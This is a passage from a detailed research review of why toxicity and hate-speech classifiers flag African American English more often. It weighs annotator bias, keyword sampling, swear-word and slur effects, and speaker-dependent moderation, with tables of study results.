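Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on Blodgett's much larger collection of unlabelled tweets. On average, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 24.6% of being "abusive", compared with 11.4% for white-aligned tweets.

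The gap also appeared when the team grouped authors by self-reported race, which didn't depend on the words in their tweets. The team ran both classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, of whom 374 were African American and 3,184 were white. With one classifier, the average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. With the Founta classifier, the average probability of "abusive" was 10.8% for African American authors and 7.4% for white authors.

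The ratio here is about 1.5, compared with about 2 when the team grouped tweets by dialect. A smaller ratio makes sense if dialect is what matters, because many African Americans tweet mostly in standard English. AAE scores had a correlation of only .21 with self-reported race. Both ratios compare flagging rates, not error rates.

None of these results shows that annotators made mistakes. The same correlations would appear if the AAE tweets in the two datasets really were ruder than the others, for example because of how researchers had searched for them. Separating the two explanations required an experiment that kept the tweets the same and changed what annotators knew.

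### Dialect and race priming

Sap and colleagues did this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, balanced by dialect and label, and assigned workers to one of three groups. Each tweet received five ratings from each group.

The control group saw only the tweet. The dialect group also saw which dialect an AI system had detected, such as African American English (AAE). The race group saw an introductory line that described the author of an AAE tweet as "likely Black/African American", a guess based on the dialect. Psychologists call this kind of prompting "priming".

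Workers answered two questions about each tweet: whether it seemed offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The team scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. In the control group, 42.5% of ratings of AAE tweets were "yes" on the question about anyone and 25.1% were "maybe", so the mean was .425 + 0.5 × .251 = .55. The results for AAE tweets were as follows:

| Group | Offensive to anyone: "yes" | Mean | Offensive to the worker: "yes" | Mean |
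|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% | .55 | 26.9% | .33 |
| Dialect priming | 33.1% | .44 | 23.2% | .30 |
| Race priming | 30.1% | .44 | 18.0% | .25 |

Both kinds of priming lowered the mean rating for "anyone" by about a fifth, and both differences were statistically significant. This is the best evidence for the annotator explanation because all three groups rated the same tweets, so neither how researchers collected them nor a real difference between dialects can account for the change. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, conclude from this result that part of the problem lies in annotation and not in the text.

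Misreading dialect is only part of the explanation. Even when workers were told a tweet's dialect, about a third of their ratings still marked AAE tweets as possibly offensive to someone. The published results cover only AAE tweets, so they don't show how far priming would narrow the difference in ratings between AAE and white-aligned English. The team also didn't train a classifier on the new labels to see whether its errors became more equal.

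Workers' answers about their own reactions fit the theory less well. Race priming had a significant effect on whether workers themselves found a tweet offensive, but dialect priming did not. If people take offence because they don't recognise a dialect, naming the dialect should make them less offended. Workers may have cared more about who was speaking than about what the words mean in AAE.

It is also unclear whether the workers understood the tweets better or just followed instructions. Both primed groups read that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, with the n-word and the ending "-ass" as examples. One sample answer for the race group marked "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game" as not toxic. A worker could give lower ratings after reading this without learning anything else about AAE. The distinction may not matter much to someone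 building a dataset, since better instructions are easy to write.

Sap and colleagues mention two other limits. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have given lower ratings because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. The groups were also fairly small, with 110 workers in the control group, 143 in the dialect group and 81 in the race group. Workers in the race group rated 83 tweets each on average, so a few unusually lenient people could have affected its results.

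### Annotators' beliefs

Some people understand a phrase in a dialect but disapprove of it and find it offensive anyway. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) compared Americans' ratings of posts with the raters' identities and beliefs. Questionnaires measured seven attitudes, including racist beliefs (such as denying that racial inequality exists), traditionalism, support for unrestricted speech, and the belief that there is one correct way to use English.

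The team ran two studies. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were in AAE, five contained swearing and five were anti-Black, with no overlap. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts drawn from existing datasets, 270 of them in AAE. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each of these posts.

The 15-post study gave the annotator explanation little support. The team had expected white participants to find the AAE posts more offensive than Black participants did, but the difference was small and not statistically significant (0.14 standard deviations). No attitude predicted how offensive people found these posts. People with more racist beliefs did rate them as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only .089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The link was much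 stronger for the anti-Black posts, which people with more racist beliefs tended to rate as less racist (a correlation of −.574).

Beliefs mattered more in the 571-post study. Conservative and traditionalist participants found the AAE posts more offensive. People with more racist beliefs also tended to, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Conservatives also rated the posts as more racist. The effect of conservatism on racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts containing a reclaimed form of the n-word (a coefficient of .465, compared with .206 for AAE posts in general).

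Swearing may explain why the two studies' results differ. The AAE posts in the 15-post study were mild, such as one that begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". Those in the 571-post study could also contain swear words and slurs. In the 15-post study, traditionalists and conservatives were the most offended by swearing in non-AAE posts, with correlations of .252 and .171. Their higher ratings of AAE posts in the 571-post study could therefore be a reaction to swearing rather than to dialect.

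The 2019 priming instructions explained that "-ass" is harmless in AAE, which helps annotators who have misunderstood it but doesn't address the objection of a traditionalist who understands it and dislikes swearing in any dialect. If AAE speakers swear more freely among friends, such an annotator could apply the same standard to everyone and still label more AAE tweets offensive.

Sap and colleagues also compared the participants' ratings with Perspective's scores for the same 571 posts. For AAE posts, the scores were closer to the racism ratings of people who believed in one correct English than to those of people who didn't. They were also slightly closer to white participants' ratings than to Black participants' ratings, though this difference was not quite significant. The team calls the comparison a pilot study.

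### Choosing annotators who know the dialect

If annotators misread AAE because they don't know it, annotators who do know it should label it differently. Several teams have compared annotators from different groups, but most selected them by race rather than dialect.

The largest comparison found almost no difference between African American raters and a control group. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a study from Google and Jigsaw, collected ratings of 25,500 comments on news articles. Each comment received five ratings from African American raters, five from LGBTQ raters, and five from a control group who were neither. The control group's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.986 times those of the African American group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

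Although the overall averages were similar, the African American and control groups' mean ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments. Each group was harsher on some of these comments, so the differences largely cancelled out.

However, this is weak evidence about dialect. The team chose a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans, but none for being written in AAE. Raters also had to answer at least 75% of a set of test questions correctly, and saw an explanation when they got one wrong. This probably filtered out people whose idea of toxicity differed from Google's, whatever their race.

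In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing knowledge of AAE itself. They asked three African American AAE speakers and nine people who didn't speak AAE to label the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many AAE features. The non-speakers saw more disgust in the AAE tweets than the speakers did. The n-word had an average effect of .29 on the non-speakers' labels and .17 on the speakers' labels. For "ass" in phrases like "I divorced his ass", the effects were .21 and .17. The feature that most influenced the speakers' labels was completive "done", which isn't a swear word.

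These results fit the idea that outsiders mistake the dialect's rougher vocabulary for hostility. But the speakers saw more of every other emotion, including anger, so outsiders don't read AAE as more negative in every respect. Three speakers are also too few to represent a dialect, and an angry or disgusted tweet isn't necessarily offensive.

Annotators may need knowledge that is more local than a dialect. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared two African American Chicagoans, chosen for their knowledge of local language and gangs, with two trained graduate students, one African American and one white. All four labelled 1,851 tweets with images from a network of young people in Chicago. The two groups largely agreed about which tweets expressed loss (a correlation of .84) but not about which were aggressive (.38). The Chicagoans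 recognised drawings of local rappers who had been killed, and could tell a hand sign that showed loyalty to a gang from one that insulted it. An AAE speaker from Atlanta might have missed these details. The study had only four annotators, and many of the clues were in the pictures, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect of dialect is.

People within a community also disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked six Black annotators about 100 posts containing the n-word. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was .19 for whether a post used the word derogatorily and .17 for whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech if its author was Black. With agreement this low, the majority label from three annotators would often depend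 on which three the researchers hired.

Annotators disagreed partly because they had only the text. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment", because one took it to be about Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so other Black Twitter users might agree more. Still, the study gives reason not to treat a few members of a group as representative of it.

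Earlier findings about annotators' race may partly reflect differences between individuals. If a study has ten Black annotators and two of them happen to be very lenient about everything, the Black group's average rating will be lower even if race has no effect. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, accounted for such differences by giving each annotator a separate baseline in a statistical model. They applied the model to four datasets of harmful language. In the two they analysed whole, with 262 and 1,385 annotators, no annotator trait, including race, had a reliable effect by itself. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects.

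Some combinations of annotator traits and wording did affect ratings. In one dataset, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. The reported effect closest to dialect involved the number of slang terms, misspellings and other words that the software couldn't classify. Hindu annotators tended to rate posts with many such words as less hateful, but Maurer and colleagues attributed this to a coincidence in which annotators received which posts. Their method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed a modest effect of race on ratings of AAE.

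Replacing human annotators with language models is unlikely to help. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of the 19 models tested rated texts in AAE as more toxic than texts in standard English.

Goyal and colleagues describe earlier research in which amateur annotators were more likely than experts (feminist and antiracist activists) to wrongly label tweets racist or sexist. But they also note that when Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on the activists' labels, it flagged AAE tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of white-aligned tweets. Either the activists misread AAE too, or much of the gap in that dataset came from something other than the annotators.

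## The view that skewed samples and single words cause the gap

A rival explanation is that the gap comes from how tweets are collected, before anyone labels them. Researchers usually look for abuse by searching for offensive words, and AAE speakers use some of those words in friendly conversation. The search therefore returns many AAE tweets with offensive words and few without them. A classifier trained on these tweets learns to treat the offensive words as proof of abuse, and perhaps also the harmless AAE words that often appear near them.

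If this view is right, hiring annotators who know AAE would not be enough. Under guidelines that count all swearing as offensive, most AAE tweets in the dataset would get the label "offensive" even if every annotator applied the guidelines correctly. The classifier would still learn very little about how AAE speakers write when they aren't swearing.

### What a keyword search collects

Hatebase lists thousands of terms, but people use some of them far more often than others. Davidson and colleagues (2019) say this is why the Davidson 2017 dataset contains so much AAE. Some terms associated with AAE speakers were more frequent on Twitter than others on the list, so tweets containing them made up more of the sample.

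The study's word counts show how strong this effect can be. The study had 1.1 million tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE and 14.5 million by people who wrote mostly in white-aligned English, so about 7% of the tweets were AAE-aligned. The n-word ending in "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of the AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, or roughly 25,000 and 22,000 tweets. A search for that word would therefore return tweets that are 53% AAE-aligned instead of 7%, and it would miss the other 98% of AAE-aligned tweets.

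Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, counted how many tweets in several datasets contain at least one of 1,532 slurs from Hatebase or 298 other swear words. Their counts give these shares:

| Dataset | Tweets | Number | Share labelled hateful, offensive or abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 | With a listed word | 24,563 | 83.7% |
| | Without one | 220 | 22.3% |
| Founta 2018 | With a listed word | 31,945 | 82.7% |
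| | Without one | 68,051 | 8.4% |

Almost every tweet in the Davidson 2017 dataset contains a listed word, so a classifier has few examples of ordinary writing in any dialect to learn from. (All the tweets came from a Hatebase search, so the 220 exceptions probably reflect a different version of the list or a different way of matching words.) The Founta 2018 dataset has plenty of ordinary writing, but flagging every tweet with a listed word, and no others, would match the annotators on 89% of its tweets, so a classifier that learns anything subtler can score only a little higher.

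The random part of Founta's sample should have reduced the problem, but 32% of the released dataset is hateful or abusive, far more than on Twitter as a whole. Most of those tweets probably came from the "boosted" part, where every tweet contained an offensive word.

Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, looked for the kinds of content that connect AAE with the "abusive" and "hateful" labels in the same dataset. A topic model finds sets of words that often occur together and treats each tweet as a mixture of these sets. They fitted a model with 30 topics to 75,023 tweets and found that most topics were only weakly linked to AAE. The main exception was a topic they named "cursing", whose typical words include "ass" and the n-word. They estimated that a tweet with an 80% probability of being AAE would draw more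 than half of its content from this topic. One example begins "i hate ole dusty ass mississippi", and they doubt that its writer meant to abuse anyone. A second topic, which mixed cursing with pornography, was also common in abusive tweets but became less common as the probability of AAE rose.

This helps explain why Sap and colleagues found that leaving out any one word hardly changed the correlation between AAE and "abusive". If a whole set of swear words produces the correlation, removing one leaves the rest in place. The topic model is not independent evidence, though. Davidson and Bhattacharya warn that the dialect model may rely on the same words as the annotators did, which would exaggerate the link between AAE and abuse.

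### Five datasets with different annotators

Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets in 2019. All five included tweets found with word lists, but their annotators were very different. Waseem and Hovy (2016) searched for 17 terms they considered hateful, then labelled 16,849 tweets themselves as racist, sexist or neither. Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets from the same search. Golbeck and colleagues (2017) searched for ten words and phrases, then labelled 20,360 tweets themselves as harassment or not. Crowdworkers labelled the Davidson 2017 and Founta 2018 datasets.

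The team used logistic regression, a simple method, for each classifier because they expected any bias to come from the data. They also avoided models already trained on large amounts of text, since these can bring biases of their own.

The team then ran the classifiers on the AAE-aligned and white-aligned tweets. They used a method known as the bootstrap, which shows how much an estimate depends on the particular tweets in a sample. A program draws 1,000 tweets at random from one group, putting each back so that it can come up again, and records the share that a classifier places in each category. It does this 1,000 times for each group and averages the shares. The results for the main categories were:

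| Training data | Label | AAE-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy 2016 | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta 2018 | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
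| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

These are flagging gaps, because nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse. The authors had expected more racist language in the white-aligned tweets, since African Americans are often the targets of racism. Only the first row fits that expectation, and the classifier hardly ever used that row's label.

Keyword searches are a simpler explanation than annotators misreading AAE, because every dataset involved them. Researchers, activists and crowdworkers in several countries could all have misread AAE in the same way, but that would be surprising. Neither explanation accounts for the spam result very well. Swearing doesn't make a tweet look like an advertisement, and an annotator who mistakes a friendly remark for an insult has no reason to call it spam.

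Many of the flags also didn't match the annotators' labels. When the team tested the classifiers on labelled tweets left out of training, annotators had labelled as hateful only about a third of the tweets that the Davidson and Founta classifiers flagged as hateful.

### Comparing tweets that contain the same word

If AAE-aligned tweets attract more flags only because more of them contain a certain swear word, the gap should disappear among tweets that all contain it. Davidson and colleagues tested this with the "-a" form of the n-word and with the b-word, a sexist insult that people also use casually. The b-word appeared in 1.7% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. They had also planned to test the "-er" form of the n-word, but only 616 tweets contained it.

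For the two datasets with the largest gaps, the shares were:

| Training data | Label | n-word: AAE-aligned | n-word: white-aligned | b-word: AAE-aligned | b-word: white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 | Hate speech | 57.8% | 64.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| | Offensive | 41.8% | 34.7% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Founta 2018 | Hateful | 91.2% | 93.0% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| | Abusive | 8.6% | 6.7% | 92.5% | 96.8% |

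Both classifiers labeled more than 99% of the tweets in every group as either hate speech or offensive. Either word was almost always enough to get a tweet flagged, regardless of who wrote it, and the groups differed only in which label they received. The Davidson classifier labeled a smaller share of AAE-aligned n-word tweets as hate speech than of other n-word tweets, which reverses the gap from the first experiment. It labeled a larger share of them offensive because almost every tweet it didn't label as hate speech was labeled offensive instead.

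One gap was wider among tweets with the b-word than among tweets in general. The Founta classifier labelled AAE-aligned tweets with the b-word hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones, compared with 1.8 times for tweets in general. More of the AAE-aligned tweets may also have contained the n-word, which this classifier labelled hateful more than 90% of the time. The authors didn't test combinations of words, but they expect that other keywords account for some of the remaining differences.

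The gaps for the other datasets mostly shrank without disappearing. With either word, the ratio for harassment fell from 1.4 to 1.1. Among tweets with the n-word, the classifiers trained on the two Waseem datasets still labelled AAE-aligned tweets sexist about 1.5 times as often. The "-a" form of the n-word occurs in only ten tweets in those datasets, so other vocabulary must have raised the scores. The b-word is a likely candidate, because the Waseem and Hovy classifier labelled about 95% of tweets containing it sexist.

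Nearly all these differences were statistically significant, even the one between 98.8% and 99.1%, so their size is a better guide to their importance. The experiment is good evidence that certain words are enough to make classifiers flag a tweet. It doesn't show that two words cause the whole gap, because together they appear in at most 4% of AAE-aligned tweets, and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%.

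### Replacing the swear words

A more direct test is to remove the swearing from a tweet and see whether the classifier still flags it. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained one BERT model on the Davidson 2017 dataset and another on the roughly 50,000 tweets from the Founta dataset that were still online. They ran both on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's model scored at 0.9 or higher for AAE.

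To replace swear words, the team used word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the program can find close substitutes. For example, "ass" became "butt" and the n-word became "man". The team made new versions of about 6,000 tweets this way.

| Training data | Label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced | All 50,000 AAE tweets |
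|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 | Hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% | 28.5% |
| Founta 2018 | Hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% | 19.9% |

Harris and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of roughly 20 to 30%, meaning percentage points for individual labels. With the labels combined, the share of tweets flagged fell from 98.6% to 66.0% with one model and from 95.7% to 56.5% with the other. Because the rest of each tweet stayed the same, the new words must have caused the change.

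More than half of the edited tweets kept a flag, however, and the models flagged them more than twice as often as AAE tweets in general. Some of the edits failed. Of 50 that the team checked by hand, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning, but others swapped a rude word for a slightly less rude one. Both models still flagged "Brittany dry butt", which may be an insult anyway. The Founta model changed its label for 217 tweets from "abusive" to "hateful" after editing. People who swear in a tweet may also be ruder in the rest of it, but the team couldn't check this because nobody had labelled these tweets.

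The test also includes no white-aligned tweets. Replacing swear words would presumably reduce flags on those too, so the study shows that swearing leads to flags but not how much of the dialect gap it causes.

Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word test. They had to build their own replacement list because Harris and colleagues had not published their code or fully described their method. Flags again became less common, but they found the results "very sensitive" to the choice of replacements, possibly because the closest match for a swear word is sometimes another rude word. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but the figure of 20 to 30 points depends on one team's word list.

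Swear words don't always have this effect. Sabadin and colleagues point out that the four models in the original *HateCheck* study were almost perfect on harmless swearing such as "That's a great fucking idea", but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. They suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. This fits the idea that classifiers treat a word as proof of abuse when their training data lack harmless examples of it. However, *HateCheck* only tests whether a classifier labels a post as hateful, so one with a separate "offensive" label could apply it to the swearing example and still pass.

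### Grammar

Harris and colleagues also looked for an effect of AAE grammar. They listed words and phrases from four categories, searched the 50,000 tweets for them, and compared how often each model flagged the matches.

| Tweets | Number | Davidson model: offensive | Founta model: abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AAE tweets | 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% |
| Auxiliary verbs, such as "finna" | 4,169 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
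| Markers of how an action unfolds, such as habitual "be" | 1,211 | 27.9% | 21.5% |
| Other words before a verb, such as "ain't" | 1,893 | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Sentence patterns, such as double negatives | 138 | 25.4% | 20.3% |

No category made much difference, and the authors conclude that none of the four affects classification by itself. But they compare AAE tweets with other AAE tweets. A tweet without "finna" may still contain "gon", "iont" or a missing "is", so the rows could look just as similar if a model gave higher scores to AAE features in general. The list is also imprecise, because it includes "wanna" and "gonna", which most Americans use, and a few phrases that contain the n-word or the b-word.

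Comparing each AAE sentence with a standard English version avoids this problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* did so with 20 pairs of short messages. The AAE versions had the same content but used features such as habitual "be", a missing "is", double negatives and "gon'". On average, the 19 language models labeled the AAE version toxic 9 percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often.

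Since the dialect changes involved grammar and pronunciation, swearing can't explain these differences. However, twenty invented pairs are a small sample, and the systems tested were general-purpose language models, not classifiers trained on the Davidson or Founta datasets. Grammar could affect one kind of system and not the other. Harris and colleagues might also have found an effect if they had used standard English versions for comparison, which they recommend for future work.

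### Six scoring tools

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tried to separate AAE vocabulary from swearing, grammar and meaning. They compared six tools. Perspective, Detoxify, and a version of Detoxify designed to be less biased score toxicity, while Flair, TextBlob and Vader score how positive or negative a text is.

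The team used 500 tweets, half of them in AAE, and two collections of interviews, one with African Americans and one with white people from Ohio. They also collected captions from YouTube reviews of highly rated films. The reviews had similar subject matter, and each had a single speaker, which ruled out arguments between people.

For each text, they counted expressions listed in *Black Talk*, an AAE dictionary with more than 1,800 entries. They then used a regression to estimate how these expressions affected the scores, holding constant the number of swear words, other types of vocabulary, and parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. In the tweets, AAE expressions raised the scores from Perspective (a coefficient of .22) and Detoxify (.18), but had no significant effect on scores from the less biased version. The coefficients for swear words were about four to five times as large, at .86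 and .95. Each coefficient is the estimated difference in score between the highest and lowest counts in the data, so it depends partly on how many of these expressions or swear words the most extreme tweets contain.

Even after the team controlled for swear words and dictionary expressions, all three toxicity tools gave slightly higher scores to the tweets in AAE, with coefficients between .05 and .13. But in the interviews, the speaker's group made no significant difference once vocabulary was controlled for.

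To control for meaning, Resende and colleagues searched for pairs of texts that a language model rated as similar but that had scores at opposite extremes. They found 243 such pairs in the interviews. In 77% of these, the text with the worse score had more AAE expressions, and in 12% it had fewer. In the 568 pairs from YouTube, the figures were much closer, at 48% and 37%. The team counted two texts as similar if their similarity rating was above 0.5 out of 1, so some pairs may have had quite different meanings.

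The study's biggest weakness is its measure of dialect. The white interviewees averaged 480 "AAE expressions" per interview and the African American interviewees averaged 434, so the dictionary must contain many expressions that other Americans use just as often. A higher score for texts with more of these expressions could reflect slang or informality in general.

### Gaps that remain without swearing

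Resende and colleagues also repeated their analysis without any text that contained one of 363 swear words, and found no significant difference in the results. This tested whether AAE expressions went with higher scores in texts that had no swearing. Harris and colleagues, who found a large effect, instead started with tweets that contained swearing and measured what happened when it was removed. The two findings can both be right if classifiers respond strongly to swear words and more weakly to other features of AAE.

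Spelling may be one of those features. In an example from Resende and colleagues, "I can't forget you" scored 4% on Perspective and "Cant fuhgit you" scored 24%. On the less biased version of Detoxify, the scores were 2% and 53%. The second sentence has no swear word, although "fuhgit" may look enough like a disguised one to raise the score. This is weak evidence because it is a single example, and neither the swear-word test nor the grammar test measured the effect of spelling separately.

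The effects of sampling and annotation are also hard to separate. A keyword search can fill a dataset with AAE tweets that contain "ass", but a classifier learns to flag the word only if annotators label most of those tweets offensive. When Sap and colleagues told annotators about a tweet's dialect, offensiveness ratings of the same tweets fell, which a skewed sample can't explain. Researchers could measure the two effects separately by having the same annotators label both a keyword sample and a random sample of AAE tweets, then training a classifier on each. None of these teams did this or replaced the same swear words in AAE and white-aligned tweets to see how much of the gap remained.

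## Whether the same words should be judged differently for different speakers

Better samples and better-informed annotators can fix a post's label only if the post has a correct label. When a post contains a reclaimed slur, the correct label may depend on who wrote it and for whom, but most classifiers receive only the text. Some researchers therefore want moderation to consider who is speaking rather than apply the same rules to everyone.

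### The case for considering the speaker

Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, argue that offensiveness is a relation between people, not a fixed property of words. On this view, judging a post means considering its author, the person it addresses, anyone it names and anyone else who sees it, and how much power each of them has in society.

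Díaz and colleagues' main example is mock impoliteness among drag queens, who exchange slurs and sexual insults as a sign of friendship. The practice also helps them build "a thick skin" against people who use the same words with hostility. Díaz and colleagues compare this to the Cynics, ancient Greek philosophers who used insults to criticise social conventions and trained themselves to endure hardship.

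Díaz and colleagues don't think a shared identity excuses every insult. Someone new to drag may mistake a mock insult for a real one, so the recipient has to recognise the practice and consent to it. Consent alone isn't enough, because two homophobes could willingly exchange slurs about gay people. Moderators would also have to consider how the exchange affects members of the insulted group who see it. Díaz and colleagues would allow offensive language where there is a "verifiable absence of harm", which would be hard to establish for a public tweet.

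### The case for identical rules

A site with identical rules for all users either allows a word from everyone or from no one. The main arguments for identical rules are practical. A site often doesn't know who its users are, users can lie, and information about race or sexuality is sensitive. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge all three problems, even though they favour considering the speaker. They cite Rachel Dolezal, a white American activist who had presented herself as black, as an example of lying.

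Readers often don't know who wrote a post either. A drag queen may write a tweet for friends who understand the joke, but strangers see it too. Díaz and colleagues accept that people who misunderstand mock impoliteness might come to regard the insults as normal.

### The two spellings of the n-word

The n-word is a difficult case for both approaches. Davidson and colleagues explain that the "-er" spelling is generally a racist insult, though victims sometimes repeat it when describing abuse. The "-a" spelling reflects the dropped final "r" in AAE pronunciation, and African Americans typically use it innocuously.

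A classifier could treat the "-a" and "-er" spellings differently without knowing anything about the author. This would prevent some mistakes, but spelling is a poor guide to who is writing. The "-a" form appeared in nearly as many white-aligned tweets as AAE-aligned ones, and the "-er" form was about equally rare in both groups, at four or five tweets in every 100,000.

Some earlier studies counted the "-a" form of the n-word as hateful. Davidson and colleagues let the annotators of their 2017 dataset decide, and many chose "offensive". Critics objected that the word should never count as offensive, since so many AAE speakers use it. Davidson and colleagues agree that moderators shouldn't penalise African Americans for using the word. But they leave open what should happen when a white user applies it to a black user, and how much the answer should depend on the relationship between the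 two.

Applying the same rule to every speaker gives a clear answer, but banning a slur that black users also use as a friendly term removes friendly messages between them, while allowing it lets white users taunt them with it. Taking account of the speaker could avoid this choice, but moderators would need to know the race of both users and agree on how it should affect their decisions.

Members of the targeted groups in Chance and colleagues' study disagreed about other slurs as well as the n-word. Krippendorff's alpha across all the questions was .06 for the n-word, .15 for a homophobic slur and .21 for the b-word. Members still disagreed when the study specified the author's identity. Alpha for whether to report a post was .18 if the author belonged to the group and .15 if not.

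### Testing language models on reclaimed slurs

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a speaker's identity affects the way people and software classify speech. The paper uses "gender-queer" for anyone whose gender identity falls outside social norms, including transgender and non-binary people.

The team started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They looked for tweets that used slurs without apparent hostility but that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important". They then filled each blank with eight LGBTQ slurs in turn.

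Six transgender and non-binary annotators rated the texts, with two annotators per text. They judged each text twice, once as if the author belonged to the group the slur names (an insider) and once as if the author did not (an outsider). They rated 15.5% of texts as harmful when they assumed an insider wrote them and 82.4% when they assumed an outsider did.

The annotators' instructions account for part of this difference. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm applied only to outsiders. Stereotyping a minority, for example, counted as harmful only if an outsider did it. But the annotators' judgments also depended on how the post used the slur. They were more likely to see harm in an insider's post if it applied the slur to someone else, and less likely to see harm in an outsider's post if it quoted the slur or objected to it.

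The team then gave three language models the same definition of harm. In one version, they also told the models whether each post's author was an insider or an outsider. In another, they added four example posts with explanations of the correct answers.

The paper reports recall, the share of harmful posts that a model caught, and precision, the share of its flags that were correct. Together with the 15.5% figure, these give a rough false positive rate for posts by insiders. Out of 1,000 such posts, 155 would be harmful and 845 harmless. With only the definition, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 97%, so it would catch 150 of the harmful ones. Its precision was 18%, so those 150 correct flags would come with about 685 wrong ones, and 685/845 is 81%. The same calculation for each model gives:

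| Model | Information given | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Definition only | 97% | 81% |
| | Definition, identity and examples | 90% | 37% |
| LLaMA 2 | Definition only | 90% | 70% |
| | Definition, identity and examples | 78% | 21% |
| Mistral | Definition only | 65% | 38% |
| | Definition, identity and examples | 28% | 11% |

Adding the author's identity without examples made little difference to LLaMA 2, which wrongly flagged an estimated 77% of harmless posts. Examples helped LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 much more, probably because they showed how insiders use slurs. Mistral flagged fewer posts of every kind and missed most of the harmful ones. All three models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

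The models tended to make the opposite mistake with posts by outsiders. Given only the definition, GPT-3.5 caught 64% of the harmful posts and LLaMA 2 caught 54%. Both caught 80% when told that the author was an outsider. Perspective and Detoxify, which cannot take such instructions, caught less than half. A tool that gives a sentence the same score regardless of its author cannot match annotators who judge it differently for insiders and outsiders.

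The choice of slur also affected the models' scores more than the annotators'. When the team gave the models only the definition, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with no more than 5% for the annotators. Its effect on the models' scores shrank as the team gave them more context.

Dorn and colleagues report that the models performed worst on 464 posts whose wording showed that the author was an insider, for example by referring to the group as "us". Precision was only 5% to 8% when the models had just the definition. But the recall figures imply that only about 15 of these posts were harmful, and precision is bound to be low when harmful posts are so rare. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts in this set, compared with 81% for insiders' posts in general, so the wording may have helped a little.

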